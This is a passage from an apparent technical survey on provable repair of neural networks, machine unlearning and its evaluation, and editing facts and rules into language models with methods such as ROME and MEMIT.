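3. Build a support network *s* that equals 1 on the piece and falls to 0 just outside it. A number γ sets how quickly it falls.
4. Add relu(*p* + *Ks* − *K*) − relu(−*p* + *Ks* − *K*) to the original output, where *K* is at least as large as *p* can get in either direction.

When *s* is 1, the added expression equals *p*. When *s* is 0, both terms are 0 and the output stays as it was.

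The same construction works on part of a piece. For the interval from 2 to 3, the correction is −0.5. With γ = 10, the output falls from 1 to 0.5 between 1.9 and 2, stays there until 3, and returns to 1 by 3.1. The output at *x* = 5 is unchanged. Raising γ to 100 narrows each transition to a width of 0.01 but makes it ten times steeper. The output is still continuous, but a very steep slope may be as hard for a controller to follow as a jump.

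Fu and Li prove that a patch can always be found and that it doesn't change pieces that don't touch the repaired one. If γ is large enough, neighbouring pieces that obeyed the rule still do, and a new patch does not break an earlier one. A box with 784 inputs, one for each pixel in an image of a handwritten digit, has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. To avoid listing them, Fu and Li use the dual of a linear program, a second program whose solution gives an upper limit on the first.

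Fu and Li compared REASSURE with Sotoudeh and Thakur's method on HCAS, a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs and about 3,000 weights. The rule was to advise "strong right" when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, and the network broke it on 87 pieces of the input space. Both methods repaired all 87. REASSURE took 2.5 seconds and lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 97.8%. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method took 26 seconds, mostly to list the pieces' corners, and lowered accuracy to 85.6%. When Fu and Li repaired only 20 or 50 of the pieces, Sotoudeh and Thakur's method spoiled 8% of the correct pieces they checked on the other side of the aircraft, while REASSURE spoiled none.

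Local patches can add many weights to a network. Each patch added 66 on average, so 87 patches added about 5,700, almost twice the size of the original network. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method adds only one copy of the network, however many pieces it repairs.

A local repair also does little to improve the network outside the repaired region. Fu and Li repaired 100 misclassified digits from a test set of 10,000, and test accuracy rose from 98.0% to 99.0%, a gain that comes entirely from the repaired digits. Sotoudeh and Thakur's wider changes, by contrast, raised accuracy on foggy digits outside the repair by more than 40 points. Side effects outside the region can therefore be useful when similar inputs have the same fault, and harmful when the rule applies only inside the region.

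For large networks, Fu and Li attach the patch to an inner layer, which confines it to a region of the network's internal features but no longer to a region of the input images. Repairing an image network with about 60 million weights on 50 photographs this way lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 83.1% to 81.3%. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, applied to the last layer, lowered it to 68.9%.

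One test of REASSURE resembles deliberate forgetting. A network's developers had trained it to give secret, prearranged answers to 100 images, a watermark that lets an owner recognise a stolen copy. REASSURE changed all 100 answers and left test accuracy at 96.8%. But the original weights remain under the patches, so deleting the patches would restore the watermark.

### Bounds instead of corners

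Later methods try to keep the network's original form and to cover regions with more dimensions. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) repairs regions defined by their corners without adding a second copy of the network or a patch. Other methods replace the list of pieces with bounds on what each unit can output.

The simplest bounds treat units as if they varied independently. For *x* between 2 and 3, the first unit in the example lies between 2 and 3 and the second between 1 and 2. These ranges allow an output of up to 3*a* + *b*, which is 2 for the original weights, although the true output is 1. Lowering this bound to 0.5 means reducing *a* to 0.5, twice the change that the corners require. This guarantees the rule, but it lowers f(3) to −0.5, which is further than the rule requires.

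*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* describes a simple method of this kind.

The method in the 2026 paper computes a box containing every value that can reach the network's final layer, then uses a constraint solver to find new final-layer weights that make the rule hold for the whole box.

Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, tighten the bounds and write them as functions of the new weights, so that a linear program can choose the weights and prove the rule at the same time. Their method, PREPARED, edited networks that broke rules from an annual verification competition, taking at most 45 seconds for each. Tao and Thakur also used it to make the classifications of image classifiers and BERT, a language model, stable under small changes to the input. Because the bounds are approximate, PREPARED can fail to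 find a repair even when one exists, whereas Sotoudeh and Thakur's method can prove that no repair exists for a given layer.

Some rules limit how the output changes instead of the output itself. For example, the rule that more insulin must lower the predicted glucose requires a negative slope. In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao and Thakur (2025) extended provable editing to hard limits on slopes and tested the method on image networks and on the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3.

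*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) starts with an edit that removes a skill, for example by setting a unit's output weight to zero. It then certifies that the skill is gone and other skills remain over continuous regions of inputs. It also certifies a radius, which is how far the region can grow before the guarantee fails.

The smallest repair in the two-unit example has a radius of zero, because f(2) is exactly 0.5 and the output rises above 0.5 just below *x* = 2. An engineer can add a margin by lowering the limit at *x* = 2 from 0.5 to 0.4. The weight *a* then falls to 0.7, and the output stays below 0.5 for all *x* above about 1.67, but f(5) falls further, to −0.5.

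### Checking that a rule holds

A repair based on corners includes a proof that the rule holds, but fine-tuning or an edit by hand requires a separate check. In *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin give a solver a description of the network and the negation of the rule. An input that satisfies both is a counterexample. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the rule holds for every input.

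Their small example is the network

N(*x*) = −relu(2*x* + 8) + 5 × relu(−3*x* − 7) + 2

with the rule "if *x* is at most 0, the output is at most 0". The solver looks for an *x* of at most 0 with a positive output, and *x* = −3 is one, because N(−3) = −2 + 10 + 2 = 10.

Zavatteri and colleagues use such counterexamples to retrain the network. They replace the output of 10 with the nearest permitted value, 0, add this example and others close to it to the training data, train again and repeat the check. When the loop stops, the rule holds everywhere, but the loop may run for a very long time because each round can produce a new counterexample. They applied the method to a robot that has to behave acceptably around people and animals, using networks with 54 to 100 hidden units.

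The checks become slow because the solver has to consider each ReLU unit both on and off. With 54 units, there are up to 2⁵⁴ combinations (about 18 quadrillion), although a good solver rules out many at once. *Prophecy* (2025) reduces the work on networks such as ACAS Xu by splitting the proof at an inner layer. It first finds a pattern of active units that guarantees the desired output, then proves that every input in the region produces this pattern. The second step involves only the layers up to the split, and other proofs about the same output can reuse the pattern.

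Networks with curved activation functions have no linear pieces, so checkers enclose each curve between straight lines. Until recently, researchers had to derive these lines by hand for each function. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, compute them automatically from basic facts about the function, such as a limit on its steepness. Their method verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as the best existing methods.

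### Contradictory and complete sets of rules

Wurm's proof that checking a single rule is co-NP-complete, described at the start, covers rules about boxes, rules with slanted borders, M-of-N rules and rules about rising or falling outputs. In the same 2025 paper, Wurm asks two questions about sets of rules, independent of any particular network.

The first is whether the rules are consistent, meaning that some network could satisfy them all. "If *x* is at most 0, the output is 0" contradicts "if *x* is between −1 and 1, the output is 1", since both apply at *x* = 0. For ReLU networks, rules can conflict even when their regions don't overlap. A ReLU network cannot output at most 2 for every speed below 0.8 and at least 3 from 0.8 upwards, because its output changes continuously with speed. Wurm proves that if there is a gap between the regions and each rule permits some output, some network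 satisfies all the rules. An engineer would therefore leave a transition zone between two regions with different limits.

Deciding whether a set of box rules is consistent is co-NP-hard in general, so it is at least as hard as checking whether a rule holds. An engineer who combines hundreds of limits from different experts may have no quick way to tell whether any network could satisfy them all.

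Wurm also asks whether the rules are exhaustive, meaning that they permit at most one output for each input. Deciding this is co-NP-hard too. Both questions are easy for rules about rising or falling outputs. Any constant function obeys all such rules, so they are always consistent and never exhaustive.

Wurm also proves that if a finite set of box, slanted or M-of-N rules is consistent and exhaustive, the only ReLU network that satisfies it computes a constant. These rules restrict the output but cannot tie it to the exact input, so they cannot single out a network whose output varies. Any such network has a small box of inputs where its output slopes and each rule applies either everywhere or nowhere. Moving the outputs around slightly inside this box gives a different network that satisfies the same rules. No finite list of such rules can therefore replace a ReLU network whose output varies.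 The exact rules for a DCS do not contradict this, because a DCS's output is constant within each cell and jumps between cells.

### How hard repair is in general

Sotoudeh and Thakur's linear program can be solved quickly once the corners are known, but the number of corners can grow exponentially, and the method changes only one layer. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) considers the general question of whether changing at most *k* weights, anywhere in the network, can make the rule hold over its region.

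How hard it is to find the new weights depends on whether they can take any value or only values from a finite set, such as the numbers a chip can store. With a finite set, a program could guess the weights and then check the rule, so the problem is at most one level above checking in the standard ranking of difficulty. With continuous weights, Wurm places the problem in a class that involves polynomial equations over the real numbers, because weights in different layers multiply one another. Both results are upper limits. Wurm expects the problem to be that hard but has not proved it.

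The distinction matters in practice because many repair tools search among continuous weights and then round the result. If the chip in the two-unit example stored only one decimal place, 0.75 would become 0.8. Then f(2) would be 0.6 and the rule would fail. The engineer has to check the rounded network or leave enough margin for the rounding.

### Training after the repair

A repair's guarantee covers only one set of weights, so it generally does not survive further training. Sotoudeh and Thakur, like Fu and Li, measured their networks directly after the repair and did not train them again. The two-unit network shows how quickly further training can break the guarantee.

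After the repair, f(5) is −0.25, although the right answer is still 1. Suppose the network takes one training step on this example, with a squared error and a learning rate of 0.01. The weight *a* rises from 0.75 to 0.875 and *b* from −1 to −0.9. Now f(2) is 0.85, above the limit of 0.5. The side effect caused this failure, because the repair had made a correct output wrong and training changed the weights to correct it.

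A local patch avoids that pressure, since it leaves f(5) at 1. But it subtracts a fixed 0.5 between 2 and 3, whatever the underlying network computes. If later training raises the network's output there from 1 to 1.2, the patched output becomes 0.7, whereas an output layer that caps the value would still return 0.5. Fu and Li's guarantee that a new patch does not break an earlier one helps with repeated repairs only while the original weights stay fixed.

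Repairing the network after every update would restore the rule each time. Repairing ten slices takes 21 seconds, which is fast enough for a network that learns overnight but too slow for a controller that learns many times a second.

The engineer could instead confine the weights to ranges in which the rule always holds, much as the York group confined its fuzzy rules. In the repair with a margin, *a* = 0.7 and *b* = −1. If training can move each weight by at most 0.03, the highest possible f(2) is 2 × 0.73 − 0.97 = 0.49, and f(3) is lower still. No training data can break the rule, so nobody has to check it again. However, the network can learn very little, and f(5) will stay far from 1.

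This calculation is easy because only the output weights change. If weights in several layers can change, they multiply one another, and checking the corners of their ranges is no longer enough. Wurm studied the same question for weights that hardware faults might alter within known limits. For ReLU networks, deciding whether every permitted setting is safe is as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials is true for all real numbers. An engineer who wants a lasting guarantee therefore has good reason to let only the last layer learn.

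## Removing the influence of chosen data

Repairing a network changes its outputs in a region, regardless of which training examples produced the original outputs. Sometimes the problem is the examples, because a person has withdrawn their records or a sensor turned out to be faulty. The engineer then needs a rule about the training data instead of the outputs.

### From a rule to a forget set

The rule "forget every record from this person" divides the training data into a forget set, which holds the records that satisfy the rule, and a retain set, which holds all the others. The rule "forget every input in this box" works the same way. A flight at speed 0.75 and altitude 6 is inside the box, so it goes into the forget set, and a flight at speed 0.9 is outside, so it stays in the retain set.

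The box rule may achieve less than the engineer expects. If the engineer trains the small aircraft network from scratch on only the flights outside the box, and those flights follow the same pattern, *w* still ends up near 10 and the output at speed 0.75 is still about 2.8, even though the network has never seen the data from the box. For an engineer who wants to remove the behaviour itself, *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* proposes a different reference, a network trained without any examples of that behaviour, even those outside the forget set.

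A request may also not specify which data to remove. Jha, Allouah and Khatua (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, studied requests to stop a language model from reproducing a song or a book. The person who asks cannot know which documents, quotations and near copies in the training text make the reproduction possible. On their benchmark, CLEANSLATE, selecting passages by matching words often suppressed the requested text only weakly. Selecting passages by a method that took account of how the result would be evaluated suppressed the text almost completely, but also made the model worse on content that nobody had asked it to forget.

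### Exact and approximate removal

The mean of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 16 is 6. If the 16 was a mistake, a program that has kept only the mean and the number of values can still delete it:

(5 × 6 − 16)/4 = 3.5

This is the mean of 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the result is the same as if the program had never received the 16. The formula works because each value contributes separately to a sum, regardless of the order in which the values arrive.

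Training a network involves chance, so "the same as retraining" needs a more careful definition. Two networks that learn from the same data in a different random order end up with different weights. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore compares probabilities. After exact unlearning, every possible network must be as likely as if training had never used the deleted data.

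Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, define an approximate version. For every set *T* of possible networks, it requires

e^−ε ≤ P(network after removal is in *T*) / P(retrained network is in *T*) ≤ e^ε

With ε = 0 the removal is exact. With ε = 0.1 the two probabilities differ by at most about 10%, and with ε = 1 one can be up to about 2.7 times the other. A looser version also allows a small probability δ that the limit fails.

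Even if the weights are close to those of a retrained network, they can still reveal that a removed record was in the training data. Suppose only one training record uses a certain input, and the weight for that input would be exactly zero without the record. If a removal method lowers the weight from 5 to 0.001, anyone who sees that it isn't zero knows that the record was there.

An engineer could instead limit in advance how much any single record can influence the network, a technique known as differential privacy. Guo and colleagues point out that this makes removal unnecessary, but that most models trained this way lose a lot of accuracy. Bourtoule and colleagues object that a deleted record still has some influence.

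### Why a deep network has no deletion formula

One training example can change how a network learns from later ones. Suppose a single ReLU unit outputs max(0, *w*), and each example moves *w* halfway to that example's answer as long as the unit is on. The weight starts at 1. A faulty example with the answer −3 moves it to −1, which switches the unit off. The next example has the correct answer 3, but *w* stays at −1 because the unit is off.

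Without the faulty example, the correct one would have raised *w* to 2. Undoing the faulty example's step of −2 brings *w* only to 1, because the faulty example also stopped the unit from learning from the correct one. Similarly, deleting a DCS cell leaves traces of its data in the neighbouring cells.

Training a deep network takes a huge number of such steps, and each depends on all the earlier ones. Bourtoule and colleagues add that random batches and parallel computing make the history hard to reconstruct, and that no efficient method can measure what one example contributed to the final weights. The reliable way to remove an example's influence is to return to a copy of the weights saved before the network saw it.

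### Retraining only the affected part

Bourtoule and colleagues built a training method around such copies. They call it SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated":

1. Split the training data into shards, with each record in only one shard.
2. Train a separate network on each shard, without passing any updates between them.
3. Divide each shard into slices, add them to the training one at a time, and save the weights before each new slice.
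4. For a new input, combine the answers of all the networks, for example by majority vote.
5. To delete a record, return to the weights saved before its slice and train that one network again without the record.

The removal is exact because the other networks were never trained on the record, and the retrained network starts from weights that the record had not yet influenced.

In their main experiment, Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards with 50 slices each, and compared the computation needed for deletion with that needed to retrain a single network from scratch. Their analysis implies that *K* random deletion requests affect 20 × (1 − 0.95^*K*) shards on average.

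| Data | Records | Requests | Shards affected (calculated) | Speed-up | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 250,000 | 8 | 6.7 | 4.63 times | Under 2 points |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 604,833 | 18 | 12.1 | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) | 1,281,167 | 39 | 17.3 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

The speed-up shrinks as the requests spread over more shards, and it disappears at about 60 requests. Bourtoule and colleagues consider this acceptable because, in practice, requests concern only about one record in a million.

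Accuracy falls sharply on ImageNet because each network is trained on only about 64 photographs per category. The drop can be much smaller if the networks start from a network already trained on public data. In one such test, with ten shards and a smaller set of photographs, the correct category was among the top five answers almost as often as with a single network.

An engineer who expects rules such as "forget every record from this person" can put all of a person's records in one shard. Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest grouping people who are likely to request deletion, but warn that this could make the predictions less fair. Rules about a kind of input are harder to plan for. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) uses SISA to delete whole categories of images, and random splitting would spread a category over every shard.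 If the engineer puts every flight from a box in one shard, deletion requires retraining only one network, but the other 19 will have trained on no flights from the box and can outvote the one that has.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) identifies a further condition for SISA's exact guarantee, that deletion requests don't depend on the model's outputs. People may break this condition by asking for deletion because of what a model has produced about them. The paper gives a modified version of SISA, with shards chosen independently of one another, whose guarantee covers such requests.

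### Correcting the weights directly

Guo and colleagues avoid retraining by calculating how far the deleted record had pulled the weights. Their update is

new weights = old weights + *H*⁻¹Δ

where Δ is the slope of the deleted record's error at the old weights, and *H* describes how sharply the error on the remaining data curves.

The mean is an example, because it is the number *m* that minimises the sum of squared distances to the data. At *m* = 6, the slope of the squared distance to 16 is 2 × (6 − 16) = −20, and the curvature from the other four values is 2 × 4 = 8. The update gives 6 − 20/8 = 3.5, the same answer as before. The update is exact for every linear model that minimises squared error.

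For other errors, the updated model differs slightly from one retrained without the deleted record, and this difference could reveal something about the record. Guo and colleagues hide the difference by adding a random term to the error during the original training. After each deletion, they add an upper limit on the new difference to a running total, and they retrain once the total exceeds what the random term can hide.

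One experiment used photographs of scenes from the LSUN dataset. A network trained on public images extracted features from each photograph, and a linear model learned to classify the photographs from those features. The linear model was 88.6% accurate without any provision for deletion, and 83.3% accurate when set up to allow more than 10,000 deletions before retraining. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. In a test on handwritten 3s and 8s, the most influential records were oddly shaped digits, apparently because the model had memorised their details.

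The proof requires an error curve with a single lowest point, which deep networks don't have, so the method applies only to a linear last layer. The layers below it must be trained on public data or under differential privacy. With a strict privacy limit, a house-number classifier whose lower layers were trained under differential privacy reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely under differential privacy.

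### Training against the forget set

Most approximate methods for deep networks simply train them further. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, analysed a 2023 competition in which more than 1,100 teams tried to make a network that estimated people's ages from photographs forget some of those people. Most of the leading entries had two phases:

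- The erase phase damages what the network has learned from the forget set, for example by resetting some layers, adding noise to the weights, or training the network to give every answer the same probability on those photographs.
- The repair phase trains the network on the retain set to restore its accuracy.

The entry with the best forgetting score removed 99% of the weights in its erase phase, and its accuracy suffered the most.

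Gradient ascent is another way to erase data. It changes the weights to increase the error on the forget set, usually while training on other examples to keep the error on the retain set low. It can overshoot, so that the deleted data still influence the result by pushing it away from them. In the example of the mean, retraining on 2, 3, 4 and 5 without 16 would give 3.5, but minimising the sum of the squared distances to those four values minus the squared distance to 16 gives −0.67.

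*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) measured this overshoot with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models predict the same probabilities. The divergence from the reference model was 5 to 7 for gradient ascent and NPO, a related method that treats the forget set as answers to avoid. It was 2 to 4 for methods that steered the model back to its earlier behaviour on the forget set. These steering methods need a copy of the model from before it learned the data, and simply going back to that copy would also lose everything learned from the retain set.

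### Units that decay

*Machine Unlearning using Forgetting Neural Networks* (Hatua, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests a network whose units fade over time. A forgetting layer multiplies each unit's output by e^(−*t*/τ), where *t* is time and τ is the time after which 37% of the output remains. τ can be the same for all units or depend on how active each unit is.

Hatua and colleagues divided 60,000 images of handwritten digits into a retain set of 50,000 and a forget set of 10,000, and did the same with images of clothing. The networks went through five rounds, each with two passes of normal learning and four passes with the decay switched on. After each pass, they measured accuracy on new images and ran a membership test, which predicts whether an image was in the training data. A score of 0.5 means the test does no better than chance.

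They aimed for 95% accuracy with a membership score between 0.4 and 0.6, and report that their best networks achieved this on both datasets. A conventional network used for comparison did not, but the comparison is weak because, according to their description, they trained that network further on the forget set itself.

The decay doesn't single out the forget set. Hatua and colleagues show that equal fading shrinks every output by the same factor. Scores of 4 and 2 for two digits might become 2 and 1, which leaves the answer unchanged. As with zeroing and node pruning in fuzzy networks, the information lost is unrelated to any particular person's request. The later training could compensate by leaving out the forget set, but the published algorithm lists the same "training data" for both phases.

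A membership score near 0.5 doesn't prove that a network has forgotten the data, because a network that performs equally well on old and new images will get such a score even if it has learned from every image in the forget set. Hatua and colleagues observe that the score approaches 0.5 for an arbitrary forget set and that the repeated phases reduce overfitting, but they did not train a network without the forget set to see what score it would get.

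### Testing whether a network has forgotten

The two usual tests, described in *SMI* (2026), are comparison with a retrained model and membership inference. Triantafillou and colleagues combined them. They compared 1,024 networks trained without the deleted photographs with 1,024 that were trained on them and then put through an unlearning method. For each deleted photograph, they recorded each network's confidence in the correct answer and looked for the threshold that best separated the two groups.

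If FPR and FNR are the two error rates of the best threshold, the estimate of ε is the larger of

log((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR) and log((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR)

With δ close to zero, a threshold that misclassifies 10% of each group gives ε = 2.2, and one that misclassifies half of each group, which is no better than a coin toss, gives ε = 0. By this measure, several competition entries removed the influence of the chosen data better than established methods did.

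The retrained networks were still correct on 85.6% of the deleted photographs, so a correct answer doesn't show that forgetting has failed. A network that had only continued training on the retain set was correct on 93.6%. Many studies compare only these averages, but Triantafillou and colleagues found that methods with a similar gap in accuracy could have very different forgetting scores.

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) points out that an unlearned network can match a retrained one in accuracy while treating individual examples differently, and that nearly all evaluations choose the forget set at random, without considering how strongly the network has memorised each example. If unusual records are the hardest to remove, as Guo and colleagues found for digits, tests on a random forget set overstate how well a method removes an unusual person's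 data. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) found that the ranking of two unlearning methods also depended on the membership test.

A thorough test also needs many retrained networks, although the purpose of approximate unlearning is to avoid retraining even one. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that a method could undergo the full test once and then handle many requests. This approach requires good evidence that the method will perform equally well on new forget sets.

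### Blocking an answer is not removing the data

A gate that blocks answers for inputs in a chosen region, or a filter that refuses questions about a person, changes the outputs immediately, but the network may still hold the data. Suppose a program stores the mean of five values, which is 6, and refuses every question about the fifth. Anyone who knows the mean and the other four values, which add up to 14, can calculate the fifth as 5 × 6 − 14 = 16. If the fifth value is actually deleted, the program stores 3.5, the mean of the other four, which does not depend on the fifth.

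*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes a related argument about language models. A model's earlier layers produce internal values, which its last part, the decoder, turns into words. Making the decoder insensitive to a fact can reduce how much the outputs reveal about it, but removes nothing from the earlier layers.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) examines this in a small model. It cautions that freezing the earlier layers and training only the output preserves the internal representation by design, so its survival does not show that ordinary unlearning preserves it. When the earlier layers can also change, training on the other outputs can weaken the representation.

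### Do language models lose the knowledge?

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Because the authors are invented, researchers can train one model on all the facts and a reference model without the ones to be forgotten. Lee and colleagues then measure what an unlearned model still holds:

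1. They give the full model a question with its answer, and record how probable it finds the key words of the answer.
2. At one layer, they replace the full model's internal values with those of the reference model. A large drop in the logarithm of the probability shows that this layer holds the fact.
3. They repeat the replacement with values from the unlearned model. If the fact is gone, the drop is just as large. If the fact is still there, the full model can read it and the drop is small.

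The score for a layer is the second drop divided by the first, kept between 0 and 1. If the first drop is 2 and the second is 0.5, the score is 0.25, so most of the fact is still readable. The Unlearning Depth Score averages the layer scores, giving more weight to layers that hold more of the fact.

Lee and colleagues compared 20 measures by checking how well each could separate 30 models trained with the facts from 30 trained without them, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their own measure scored 0.971, while ROUGE, a common measure that compares the wording of a model's answer with the correct one, scored 0.722. Their measure was also the most stable in tests on 150 models produced by eight unlearning methods. In individual cases it detected knowledge that other measures had missed.

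*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) broke internal values down into separate features and found that most approximate methods suppress information but leave it in the middle layers. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that common methods create neurons that hide knowledge instead of erasing it, and that later training can bring the knowledge back. The removal may therefore not last in a network that goes on learning.

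Pal (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared twelve unlearning methods on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Pal concludes that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates how well the methods work because it doesn't measure the model's open-ended answers.

The evidence that unlearning hides facts instead of removing them also has weaknesses. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) show that some tests add substantial new information to the model, which may reteach the facts instead of uncovering them. They conclude that evaluations can both overstate and understate unlearning. The depth score avoids reteaching because it involves no training, but it requires a model trained without the facts, which is usually too expensive outside a benchmark. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*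 (2026) also questions whether the benchmarks test the removal of a concept or mainly of the listed examples.

Researchers disagree about what counts as successful unlearning. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) counts declining to answer as true unlearning and giving wrong answers as obfuscation. Its method trains a model to assign equal probability to every option in a multiple-choice question, and the trained model refused to answer more than 90% of open-ended questions about the chosen people. Refusing is better than making false claims about someone, but a model that refuses can still contain the fact.

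*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) sets the stricter condition that the weights must not depend on the answer at all. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning should differ only by chance.

### What the law asks, and when suppression is enough

According to Bourtoule and colleagues, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to take "reasonable steps" to erase a person's data, and laws in California and Canada contain similar provisions. That phrase does not specify a value of ε or a test. Bourtoule and colleagues apply the strictest standard, under which a deleted record has no influence at all, and want the company to be able to convince the person of this. Guo and colleagues accept that weaker forms of removal may also meet people's expectations.

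*SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning in language models, defends suppression as a practical alternative to complete removal, which is hard to guarantee, may require changing all the weights and can make the model less useful. Suppression can act on the input, the internal values or the output. It can be enough when the output itself causes the harm, as when a publisher wants a model to stop reciting a book.

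Whether suppression is enough also depends on who has access to the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) says that suppression protects against people who can only ask the model ordinary questions, while true forgetting would also protect against someone who has the weights. A company that keeps its model on its own servers may therefore be able to rely on a filter, but one that publishes the weights cannot.

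When a system keeps records outside its weights, the data to be removed must be looked for there too. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that covers AI agents with their own memory, describes attempts to change the weights and the memory together. It describes removal across several independent agents as unsolved, so a rule such as "forget every record from this person" may leave copies in places that retraining does not change.

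## Adding rules to language models

Engineers often want to give a language model a new law or company policy without retraining it. The region for such a rule consists of every question the rule applies to, however the question is worded, rather than a box defined by numeric ranges.

### Changing a fact and changing a rule

Editing methods usually treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "France", "capital" and "Paris". An edit replaces the object. The model should then give the new answer to one question and its paraphrases, whereas a rule has to change the answer in every case it covers.

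Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *RuleEdit*, use a drink-driving law as an example. If a driver's breath alcohol concentration is between 0.20% and 0.80%, the penalty is a six-month licence suspension and a $1,000 fine. Suppose the law also has an exception, under which bus drivers on duty lose their licence for twelve months. Three questions then test whether a model follows the rule:

- The direct case asks for the penalty between 0.20% and 0.80%. The model only has to repeat the rule.
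- A new case asks about a driver at 0.56%, a number that the rule doesn't mention. The model has to work out that it lies in the range.
- The exception asks about a bus driver on duty at 0.56%. The general penalty is now the wrong answer.

Entering the cases one at a time would not replace the rule. Even in steps of 0.01, the range contains 61 concentrations, and entering all of them would still not cover 0.565%, which falls between two steps, or the case of the bus driver.

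### How ROME and MEMIT edit a fact

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which works on each word separately. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats a weight matrix *W* in one feed-forward part as a memory. The input to the matrix is a key *k* that stands for the subject, and the output *Wk* is a value that helps the model produce the answer. An edit takes four steps:

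1. Find a layer that matters for the fact. Add noise to the subject's words until the model loses the answer, restore the original internal values at one layer, and measure how much of the answer's probability returns.
2. Record the subject's key *k*\* at that layer.
3. Search for a value *v*\* that makes the model give the new answer.
4. Add a matrix Δ to *W* so that (*W* + Δ)*k*\* = *v*\*.

If all directions were equally common among the model's keys, the smallest such change would be

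Δ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) *k*\*ᵀ / (*k*\* · *k*\*)

The value at any other key *k* then changes by (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) × (*k*\* · *k*)/(*k*\* · *k*\*). A key at right angles to *k*\* keeps its old value, and a key close to *k*\* gets almost the whole change.

The formula suggests why a rule is harder to insert than a fact. The edit affects other questions according to how similar their keys are, regardless of whether a number lies between 0.20 and 0.80. If the keys for an ordinary driver and a bus driver are similar, the edit affects both, and the exception fails. Later layers might still separate the two cases, but the update does not ensure this.

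*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extended the idea to many facts at once. Its method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers, which *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) lists as layers 3 to 8 for the model GPT-J. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the update in each layer as

Δ = (*M* − *WK*) *K*ᵀ (*C* + *KK*ᵀ)⁻¹

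where *K* and *M* collect the new keys and values, and *C* describes the keys the layer already uses. With single numbers, let *W* = 2, *K* = 1 and the wanted value be 3. For *C* = 0.1 the edited value is 2.91, and for *C* = 1 it is only 2.5, because more existing knowledge depends on the same direction. ROME would reach exactly 3. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME demands equality where MEMIT accepts the best compromise.

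Both methods store facts in one direction, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. The ROME paper adds that it did not investigate logical or numerical knowledge, which the drink-driving rule requires.

### Do conclusions follow from an edited fact?

*Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-2 models by editing facts in them and then asking questions generated from logical rules that connect those facts to others. Answers were scored by F1, which measures how much their words overlap with those of the correct answer. After light fine-tuning, GPT-2 Large scored 24.6 out of 100 on the edited facts and 0.5 on the connected ones. GPT-2 XL, edited with a method called Knowledge Neurons, scored higher on the connected facts (14.3) than on the edited ones (1.3).

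These figures are weak evidence about reasoning. All the scores are low, the models are old, and the tables don't show how unedited models would have done on the same questions. Some of the rules are also only tendencies. In the paper's example, the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship changes from British to Australian, and her husband's is supposed to change too because spouses usually share a citizenship. A model that left him British would not be making a logical error.

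Two other projects point to the same difficulty. In *RelEdit*, Niu, Peng and colleagues found that models struggled to reason about related concepts after an edit changed a concept's definition. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses logical rules to work out which connected facts should change, then edits those too. This can update known consequences, but a rule about drivers must also cover people who are not in any database.

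### Editing a rule into the weights

In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) edited whole rules. Their benchmark, RuleEdit-200, has a similar name to Zhou and colleagues' benchmark but is separate from it. It contains 200 rules from mathematics and physics, each altered so that no model could have learned the new version from its training text. Each rule is given as a formula, a description in words and a numerical case. One altered rule changes the formula for the geometric mean of *a* and *b* from √(*a* × *b*) to √(*a* + *b*), so in the numerical case, 16 and 9 give 5 instead of 12.

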